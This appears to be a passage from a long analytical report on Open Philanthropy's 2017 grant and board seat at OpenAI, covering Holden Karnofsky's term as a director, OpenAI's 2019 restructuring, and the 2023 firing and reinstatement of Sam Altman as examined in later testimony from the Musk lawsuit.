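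Open Philanthropy partly specified how it would judge the grant. It published questions for follow-up and planned informal reviews each year, with a deeper one after three years. It would then decide about renewal by asking whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether its own involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI to become one. By that standard, the grant would have failed if the answer to both questions was no. But OpenAI could have appeared to be a positive force even if the board seat had achieved nothing, and Open Philanthropy didn't say how it would measure tangible help or how likely it thought that help was.

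It is easier to test how the foundation reached its decision. In his essay, Karnofsky distinguished a "hits-based mentality" from arrogance partly by whether funders admit their uncertainty and work hard to understand the case against their ideas. He similarly told Patel in 2023 that it would be irresponsible to enter a field on a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be wrong. People can apply these tests without knowing how the grant turned out.

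The evidence on whether Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI swayed its judgment is mixed. It acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and said that further disagreements wouldn't surprise it. It also consulted outside organisations. But it chose OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as the two laboratories most worth being close to largely on the views of its technical advisers, including the two who worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky had argued in his essay that refusing advice from friends would deprive the foundation of some of its best ideas. He proposed to limit the danger by disclosing such ties, seeking out counterarguments and consulting staff without them. Open Philanthropy did disclose the ties, but its announcement doesn't say what staff without them thought of the grant.

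The foundation now describes a stricter approach. In *Hits-Based Giving*, its 2025 rewrite of the essay, Coefficient Giving says it won't support a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Its staff forecast the odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", a notable admission because it relies on expected value. If anyone at Open Philanthropy wrote down such a forecast for the OpenAI seat in 2017, it would be better evidence of whether the foundation was overconfident than anything either side has said since.

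Coefficient Giving gives examples of bets that succeeded and bets that disappointed, but OpenAI is not among them. The successes include early support for David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on protein design. The disappointments include a gene technology against malaria that hasn't yet saved lives and a campaign for pandemic preparedness that didn't secure most of the proposed funding.

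## What the board seat was expected to do and what it changed, 2017 to 2021

Without a written forecast, the best evidence of what Open Philanthropy expected from the board seat is its March 2017 announcement. The foundation was fairly specific there about what Karnofsky would do at OpenAI and what it would later ask about the results, so readers can compare its hopes with what happened during his four and a half years as a director.

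### What Open Philanthropy expected

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing $10 million a year for three years in general support and a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board. The foundation didn't record who first suggested the seat. By giving general support, it gave up the right to insist that the money go to safety, which makes sense only if it valued a close relationship more than that restriction.

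Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of the partnership, particularly the chance to play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. By that standard, the grant failed if the partnership changed nothing, however good OpenAI's research was.

Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director, whom the foundation didn't name. He planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings, far more time than outside directors usually spend at a company. He expected to argue for alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do, and for careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation also hoped to connect OpenAI with outside groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre it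 funded.

This is the job of an advocate with good access. Someone could do it well and still persuade nobody, which supports the defenders who say Open Philanthropy never expected to control the company. But the foundation also hoped for effects beyond OpenAI. It thought safety research at a leading laboratory would make the subject more respectable and let talented people pursue it as a career. It also expected to learn more about AI and get to know the field's top researchers.

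Some of the announcement is confident and some of it is cautious:

| Subject | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | They appear "highly value-aligned" with the foundation, which knows of no remaining clear disagreements | Their starting assumptions probably differ from the foundation's, so disagreements may come |
| OpenAI's importance | If AI transforms the world within 20 years, OpenAI will fairly likely be extraordinarily important | It is very hard to predict or plan for anything more than ten years away |
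| The partnership | It is an excellent opportunity to build a field that can react to many possible futures | It is a large outlay for a relatively small chance of very large impact |
| Spreading AI widely | OpenAI's recent writing is consistent with the foundation's doubts | Spreading AI widely might reduce the risks or might increase them |

The foundation expressed much more uncertainty about the future of AI than about OpenAI. It acknowledged that the two organizations might come to disagree, but it didn't discuss what Karnofsky could do if the other directors outvoted him, what would happen if OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, or whether he would keep the seat when the grant ended. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication, so it was an unlikely place to plan for a conflict with OpenAI, and the decision makers may well have considered these problems privately.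 Still, the published case didn't depend on the seat having any power in a dispute.

Open Philanthropy also counted its informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage, because they would make it easier for the two organisations to talk. The closest were Karnofsky's ties to Christiano and the Amodeis. The foundation disclosed these ties but didn't consider that Karnofsky might lose the board seat because of them, as he later did.

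### How large the grant was

Open Philanthropy expected its readers to be surprised by the size of the grant. How large it looks depends on the comparison.

| Payment | Amount | When | Compared with the OpenAI grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million | Three years from March 2017 | |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI | $3.75 million | Three years from October 2017 | One eighth |
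| Elon Musk to OpenAI | About $38 million | 2016 to 2020 | About 1.3 times |
| Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | Agreed in July 2019 | About 33 times |

The second row comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The foundation intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget, compared with nearly a third of OpenAI's by Fowler's figure, so MIRI would depend on it more than OpenAI did.

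In the same announcement, the foundation said it had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it doubted MIRI's research and feared that a large grant might signal "a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". A year before Hoffman accused OpenAI of buying an endorsement, Open Philanthropy already believed that people read the size of a grant as a sign of approval. It gave OpenAI sixty times as much without mentioning that worry. Perhaps it thought OpenAI deserved the endorsement, since it considered the leaders' values so close to its own. In that case, the critics disagree with its opinion of OpenAI's leaders, because it understood how others would see the grant.

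The figures for Musk and Microsoft come from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a judge's 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and another $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. OpenAI (2025) claims in its countersuit that he had pledged $1 billion. If so, he paid less than 4% of it.

In its announcement, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with its share of the funding because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Six months later, on 20 September 2017, Musk, the largest of these sources, told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018, and over the next three years he gave just under $10 million, all of it for rent. During that time Open Philanthropy gave $10 million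 a year, about three times as much as Musk. Hoffman's premise that the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI was doubtful in 2017 and looks more doubtful for 2018.

The foundation's financial importance didn't last. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest a hundred times the grant's yearly instalment. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a year's exclusive licence to sell one of its models. If OpenAI's leaders had ever listened to Karnofsky because they needed his foundation's money, they had little reason to do so after that, though he still had his vote on the board.

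### One vote on a growing board

Karnofsky's influence through his vote depended on who else was on the board. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled the day after the board dismissed Altman, reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. At the end of 2017 OpenAI reported six directors: Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman (another co-founder), Chris Clark (its first chief operating officer) and Karnofsky. Karnofsky was the only one who had neither founded OpenAI nor run part of it.

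Loeber lists four directors after Musk's departure, so Karnofsky briefly had a quarter of the votes. By the end of 2020 the board had eight members, five of whom didn't work for OpenAI: Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Shivon Zilis (who had worked for Musk) and Reid Hoffman (the founder of LinkedIn, not the Hoffman who criticised the grant). Karnofsky's share of the votes had fallen to an eighth, but the outsiders together could now outvote the managers.

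This could be the seat's most important effect, if Karnofsky had a hand in choosing the new directors. Loeber couldn't find out when or how McCauley joined, or who proposed her. It's also unclear whether the outsiders thought alike, since they included a venture capitalist and an associate of Musk's.

### OpenAI's standing and its Charter

Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI research groups. It clearly did in 2020, when it released GPT-3, a language model that impressed researchers and changed many people's expectations about AI. Microsoft licensed the model exclusively. The foundation's 2017 judgment that OpenAI would probably matter a great deal if AI advanced quickly held up very well. The board seat didn't make OpenAI successful, but it would have been worthless if the company had been unimportant.

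The foundation asked about concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking". The second test is easy to meet, because four years of regular visits to a leading laboratory must have taught Karnofsky something. When he later gave up running the foundation to work directly on AI, Moskovitz praised his knowledge of the subject. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI did anything differently.

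OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles published about a year after Karnofsky joined the board, looks like a promising candidate for something the board seat changed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which concerns OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the Charter's central commitment to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others achieve that benefit. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

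The Charter is the kind of document a director with Karnofsky's brief would have wanted, but OpenAI was already moving in that direction before he arrived. By March 2017 its published writing had come closer to the foundation's view on spreading AI widely. Amodei and Christiano also worked at OpenAI and could press for the same things from inside. A draft of the Charter with Karnofsky's comments would help to separate his influence from theirs. Without one, the Charter is evidence that OpenAI's leaders were willing to put his priorities in writing, but not that they did so because of him.

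### The company of 2019

The most important decision during Karnofsky's term was to create a company that could take investors' money. According to the judge's order, OpenAI's founders grew more worried during 2017 that building AGI would cost more than they could raise in donations. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, and Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

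Jurors at the trial heard about a plan for a subsidiary with a board of twelve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk would have appointed four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had a seat each, so the founders would have controlled seven of the twelve seats. The plan was never carried out, but within months of the grant the founders were discussing a new company in which a director like Karnofsky could not have outvoted them if they stayed united.

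The judge's account of these talks mentions the four founders and Zilis, who carried messages to Musk, but not Karnofsky, who was a director at the time. This is only weak evidence that the founders left him out of the talks, because the lawsuit was about what they had promised Musk and the judge had little reason to describe anyone else's part.

The order does contain a clue that someone or something restrained the founders. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a more cautious structure, in which the nonprofit stayed in control of the new company, OpenAI LP, and investors' returns were capped.

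Governance was part of Karnofsky's job, so he may have helped bring about that change. If he did, that would be the kind of concrete difference Open Philanthropy was looking for. But there are other explanations. Brockman's notes show that he expected "a very nasty fight" with Musk over any conversion, and he later described the moral high ground as OpenAI's biggest tool. A partly nonprofit structure was also one of the options the founders had favoured in 2017 before Brockman wrote those notes.

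The safeguards were also looser than they sound. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* gives the cap on investors' returns as 100 times their original investment. An OpenAI representative testified that investors would have to receive more than $250 billion before the rest went to the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all of its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wanted such terms because Microsoft and other backers would not give billions as charity and wanted a financial return. Whatever influence Karnofsky had, it did not stop OpenAI from becoming a company that depended on investors. The grant announcement hadn't named preventing this as a goal, so it counts against the board seat only if he tried to prevent it.

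### Safety research

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence at OpenAI. Moskovitz replied that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that counterfactual influence on any board is hard to establish, and that legal limits might prevent people from sharing more.

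He had talked to Karnofsky about it, so this is close to a first-hand account. It confirms that Karnofsky played the advocate's role that the foundation had announced in 2017, but it doesn't show whether anybody at OpenAI acted on his advice.

Another forum user remembered hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the seat had led to positive changes and didn't look like a bad decision in retrospect, but that she couldn't say what the changes were because of a confidentiality agreement. This second-hand recollection may well be true, since directors do have to keep company business private, but readers can't judge the changes without knowing what they were.

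Karnofsky was supposed to encourage alignment research at OpenAI, but even if he succeeded, that might not have made the world safer. Hao points out in *Gods and Demons* that several of the methods behind OpenAI's commercial success started as safety projects. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. Others were code generation and the study of scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow. Many of the people most worried about AI came to feel that OpenAI was using their work for something opposed to their values.

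### The split with Anthropic's founders

In 2017 Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's leaders to be highly value-aligned with it on the risks of AI. By the end of 2020 the people at OpenAI who were closest to Karnofsky no longer saw the leaders that way.

According to Longterm Wiki, Dario Amodei left in December 2020, and Christiano and other researchers left around the same time. Hao writes that Amodei and the colleagues who founded Anthropic with him disagreed fundamentally with Altman about how seriously to take the risk of an AI catastrophe. Amodei also thought Altman had not been fully open about the Microsoft deal and told people whatever would get them to agree. He considered this a danger to humanity because of what OpenAI was building.

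According to a press report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Amodei and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, and resigned after they failed. The report relied on three people familiar with the attempt. It dates the episode to 2021, and the resignations may have begun in 2020, but Karnofsky was a director in both years.

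This episode is better evidence about the seat than the 2023 crisis is, because Karnofsky still held it. Safety-minded researchers he knew well brought their complaint to the board, and the board kept Altman. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley, three of the four who dismissed Altman in 2023, were also directors by the end of 2020. So either the researchers failed to convince these directors, or the directors who agreed with them were too few or unwilling to act.

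This doesn't show that Karnofsky lacked influence. He may have thought the researchers were wrong, or that dismissing a chief executive over a disagreement would do more harm than good. He also had a conflict of interest, since the leader of the complaint was the brother of the woman he was engaged to when he joined the board. If he had voted to remove Altman, OpenAI's staff could reasonably have asked whether he was acting for the mission or for his family. The personal ties that Open Philanthropy had expected to help with communication made it harder for him to act when communication broke down. We would learn more about the seat from evidence of what he said and did at that point than from anything now known about it.

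### Karnofsky's departure

Karnofsky resigned from the board in the autumn of 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release, and Loeber could date the departure only from the disappearance of Karnofsky's name from OpenAI's website between October and November. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September.

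He was right to leave, because a director of one company shouldn't be married to a founder of its competitor. If anything, he stayed rather long, since Amodei had left OpenAI about nine months before. During those months OpenAI's other leaders had reason to be careful about what they told him, which would have reduced his effective power while his formal power stayed the same.

Loeber thought that the board seat looked permanent and that Karnofsky had chosen Toner to fill it. A reader corrected him, saying that the agreement with Open Philanthropy had been for three years and had long since expired, so Karnofsky could recommend a successor but couldn't impose one. If that is right, from March 2020 Karnofsky was a director only because the other directors were content to have him.

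That counts in favour of the defenders. The foundation's payments had ended and OpenAI had Microsoft's money, yet the board kept Karnofsky for another year and a half and then took on his former colleague. The other directors evidently found him useful, or at least harmless. But it also means Open Philanthropy had no claim on the board by the time of Altman's dismissal. The foundation probably no longer had a right to the seat that critics say it should have fought harder to keep.

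### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

The critics' more serious charge is that the grant helped OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner. Moskovitz has answered it in some detail. He isn't neutral, since his money paid for the grant, but before answering he looked back through messages from 2016 and talked it over with Karnofsky.

He first rejected the idea that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy. It already existed in 2017, and he put the chance at effectively zero. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, gone to investors sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019. Its first donors might instead have given more. In either case the grant didn't speed OpenAI up, and he hoped it had slowed the company down.

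An anonymous commenter replied that critics mostly imagine an OpenAI with less money or worse terms from investors, not a world without OpenAI. Giving up a board seat looks like a large concession, and a company with better alternatives would have taken them. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers. He remembered Altman's invitation to join in as friendly, with no pressure on the foundation to accept. This fits badly with Hoffman's idea that OpenAI wanted an endorsement, although a friendly invitation can still have a motive behind it.

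Another critic argued that success in this kind of research depends partly on luck, and that money buys more attempts. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, meaning a model impressive enough to attract the next round of investment. The effect of $30 million then depends on how many draws OpenAI could already afford:

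- With no other money, 30 draws give a 26% chance of at least one winner (1 − 0.99³⁰).
- With $100 million already available, the grant raises the chance from about 63% to about 73%.
- With $1 billion available, the chance is above 99.99% with or without the grant.

The critic accepted that the grant would matter little if OpenAI had access to far more money, and Moskovitz thought it did. He pointed to the original donors' pledges of up to $1 billion, and added that investors would have backed OpenAI based on its story and some smaller results. As a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors do this.

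The court record weakens his point about the donors. Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI in September 2017 and afterwards paid only the rent, so OpenAI could hardly count on the billion. His point about investors is stronger, because Microsoft had given OpenAI discounted computing power in 2016, and in March 2018 Altman was already telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. OpenAI would probably have found investors before it ran out of money, though perhaps on worse terms.

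The size of the grant also limits how much it could have changed. At the 2017 spending rate that Fowler's figure implies, $30 million would have lasted about eleven months, and less as costs rose. If the money delayed the move to investors, as Moskovitz thinks, it probably did so by less than a year, and if it sped up research instead, it paid for less than a year of that work. The evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

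Moskovitz's defence is awkward for the grant's purpose. The easier it was for OpenAI to replace the money, the less the grant sped it up, but also the less OpenAI needed to please its funders. If the money was easy to replace, Karnofsky's influence would have rested on his vote and his ability to persuade.

### The missing review

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper review for the end of the grant, which would have been around March 2020. An Effective Altruism Forum user searched the forum and the foundation's website for the review and found nothing. The user also found no later grants to OpenAI in the foundation's database, and guessed that Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI was not a significant positive force for reducing risk.

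Open Philanthropy could have been delighted with OpenAI and still decided not to renew its grant. As a reply pointed out, OpenAI had become a capped-profit company in 2019 and had much better sources of funding, so another donation would have achieved far less. Open Philanthropy had also said only that it planned to carry out a review, and hadn't promised to publish it.

If the review exists, it would be unusually good evidence, because the reviewers could have asked Karnofsky what had changed at OpenAI while he still remembered the details. On the planned schedule, they would have finished before Amodei and his colleagues left and more than three years before the board dismissed Altman, so neither event could have influenced their conclusions.

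## What the firing and return of Sam Altman showed about the board's power

OpenAI's board kept Altman when Dario Amodei and other researchers complained about him, while Karnofsky was still a director. About three years later the board was smaller, and the four directors who wanted Altman gone had enough votes to dismiss him, but the board took him back within five days.

### How the board shrank to six

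After Karnofsky left in the autumn of 2021, the board had nine members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other six were D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Zilis, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. Three of these outsiders left in 2023. Hoffman resigned in March because he was investing in other AI companies, and Zilis left at about the same time, when Musk was starting his AI company, xAI. Hurd left in the summer to run for president. By November the remaining six directors hadn't replaced any of them.

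Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his testimony under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He hadn't thought it feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The four directors who dismissed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority on the nine-member board. When Reid Hoffman and Zilis left in March, the board shrank to seven and a majority fell from five to four. Hurd's exit left six directors, but a majority was still four. The March departures therefore did most to make the dismissal possible.

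Zilis might conceivably have been a fifth vote. She testified that several incidents had made her worry about Altman's candour, including a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he and Brockman had disclosed financial interests (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). But she also considered Altman a friend, and her position was awkward because Musk was the father of her children. Brockman testified that some directors had wanted her off the board for that reason, and that he and Altman had talked them out of it (KTVU, *Live updates*).

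The three departures in 2023 had nothing to do with effective altruism, but they raised the share of votes held by Toner and McCauley, the directors closest to the movement, from two in nine to two in six. The AI safety community therefore gained voting power on the board without taking any action.

| Director | Position | Tie to effective altruism | Vote to dismiss Altman | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
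| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None reported | Took no part | Returned as chief executive, without his board seat at first |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | None reported | Took no part | Returned as president, without his board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Sympathetic to its views on AI | For | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown think tank | Had worked at Open Philanthropy | For | Left the board |
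| Tasha McCauley | RAND | On the board of Effective Ventures | For | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Past work with Moskovitz and a seat on his company's board | For | Stayed on the board |

OpenAI's statement in September 2023 that "none of our board members are effective altruists" is hard to reconcile with McCauley's links to the movement. Semafor reported that the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, perhaps the movement's best-known figure, had named her earlier that year as one of a small group of senior people in it. She and Toner also both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is linked to the movement. OpenAI said its directors' dealings with effective altruists were largely about AI safety, which could be a fair description of D'Angelo and Sutskever. Toner and McCauley may also not have called themselves effective altruists.

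### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they had fired him. They then told Brockman that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president, and he resigned that evening. The board's public statement said it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (The Verge, 2026), but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

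The directors soon met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think this was such a case. Investors were meanwhile pressing for Altman's return. McCauley later testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

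That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, OpenAI's main safety-minded rival. Sutskever testified that Anthropic proposed a merger in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed to him the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

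OpenAI's lawyer had already walked Sutskever through the ties between Toner, Karnofsky and Anthropic's founders, implying that Open Philanthropy's circle had tried to take the company for its friends. Sutskever's account is the best available evidence for that suspicion, but it comes from one witness who disliked the idea of merging with Anthropic. The timing also counts against a plot, because directors who had fired Altman in order to merge would presumably have sorted out the practical obstacles first.

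On Sunday 19 November Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

In a letter released on Monday, OpenAI employees threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 by the end of the day. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories also had money at stake, because employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares to investors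 in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The old directors won two concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

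### What the witnesses said under oath

The directors explained little at the time. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that they had lost trust in Altman and that the dismissal was not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. She said it was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Much more became public when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity he had helped to fund. The dismissal was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty, so jurors heard a good deal from the people who had wanted Altman out.

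In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May, Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of any communication before the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In Altman's favour, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become a sensation. But a director who thought the launch too minor to need the board's approval could still reasonably expect to be told about it.

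In recorded testimony, McCauley said she was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's governance when she joined the board in 2018, because she believed it was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, but the directors came to have "real doubts" about what Altman told them. She described repeated crises that she attributed to his behaviour, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Her testimony is useful because it covers what she expected of the board as well as what disappointed her, though she was recalling those expectations after the structure had failed.

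Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered deceit and poor management by Altman. According to his deposition, the three outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

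Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her claims about events he hadn't witnessed, including why Altman had left his job running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and didn't check them with the people concerned. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him why, he answered that it "didn't occur to me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several colleagues, but he knew of no discussion among them about doing so. He didn't withdraw his accusations, but he said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

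In recorded testimony, Murati confirmed much of the substance, accusing Altman of saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another, of undermining her and of setting executives against each other. She still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of their decision, because she thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had supplied most of the evidence, and the directors had made her interim chief executive without securing her support for the firing.

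Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that she signed the letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that the staff would otherwise go to Microsoft. She still worried about the outcome, because the new directors did not seem to her to have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones. Signing the letter was therefore not always a vote of confidence in Altman, and nobody knows how many of the other 700 signers also had a different reason.

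Altman denied the central accusation, testifying that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board. He regretted what he called misunderstandings and conceded that there had been a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". He answered the charge of dishonesty by calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

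Nearly everyone who testified had an interest in the result. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink, Murati has founded an AI company, and Toner and McCauley were defending the decision that led to their leaving the board. Sutskever is the most persuasive of the accusers because he had reasons to back away from his accusations. When he gave his deposition, he still held a financial stake in OpenAI, believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and had already apologised for the dismissal. But he confirmed that he had believed what he wrote.

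### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

The investigation that Altman accepted concluded two years before the trial. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not a full report.

WilmerHale found that the directors acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI.

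The summary doesn't show whether Altman lied, because it leaves out the evidence. The two directors who commissioned the review had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The finding about what the old directors expected is easier to trust, since it matches his testimony. He had not thought that employees would cheer at Altman's dismissal, but he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way".

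The trial ended without a ruling on anyone's honesty because nine jurors decided unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The legal limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and, for the claim against Microsoft, November 2021. Jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

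The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped. Nobody asked them whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The verdict neither vindicates Altman against his former board nor shows that the court accepted the testimony against him.

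### Safety or honesty?

The directors' explanations all concern honesty. On the day they fired Altman, they cited his lack of candour. A month later Toner denied that AI safety was the reason, and in her deposition she described a pattern of behaviour related to his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. If the directors had acted on a belief that AI was advancing too fast, someone would probably have produced a message or memo showing this by now, after an investigation, a lawsuit and a good deal of journalism.

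But they thought Altman had been dishonest about several safety matters. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in November 2023. The accusation concerned whether the company's lawyer thought the model needed to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews new models. Musk's lawyer went further at trial and claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Sutskever's testimony doesn't support this claim. He said that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to, and that in 2023 he had only thought he knew.

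David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, explained why concerns about Altman's honesty and about AI safety are hard to separate. If the lawyer's version were true, he said, a board could not accept Altman's conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Any nonprofit's directors might dismiss a chief executive they couldn't believe, but OpenAI's had an extra reason to mind, because they were supposed to stop a dangerous release and needed to be able to rely on what he told them about releases. McCauley also connected the two concerns when she testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

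If the directors dismissed Altman over honesty rather than safety, his dismissal isn't an example of effective altruists using a company to carry out their theories about AI. In that case, the board also never tested whether it could stop a model on safety grounds alone. Stopping a model might have been harder, because the directors would have had to persuade the staff that their own product was dangerous, or easier, because the directors would have had a reason they could explain.

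### Did the directors ever have much power?

The safety-minded directors may never have had much power at OpenAI, and may have discovered this only when they tried to use it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to AI safety groups, told Semafor during the crisis that it showed that voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism are fragile and that the world should not rely on them.

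The failed dismissal is weaker evidence than it looks that the board lacked power. The vote was valid, and no court or regulator overturned it. The directors kept Altman off the board for more than three months, got an investigation, and helped choose their successors, which they could not have done without bargaining power.

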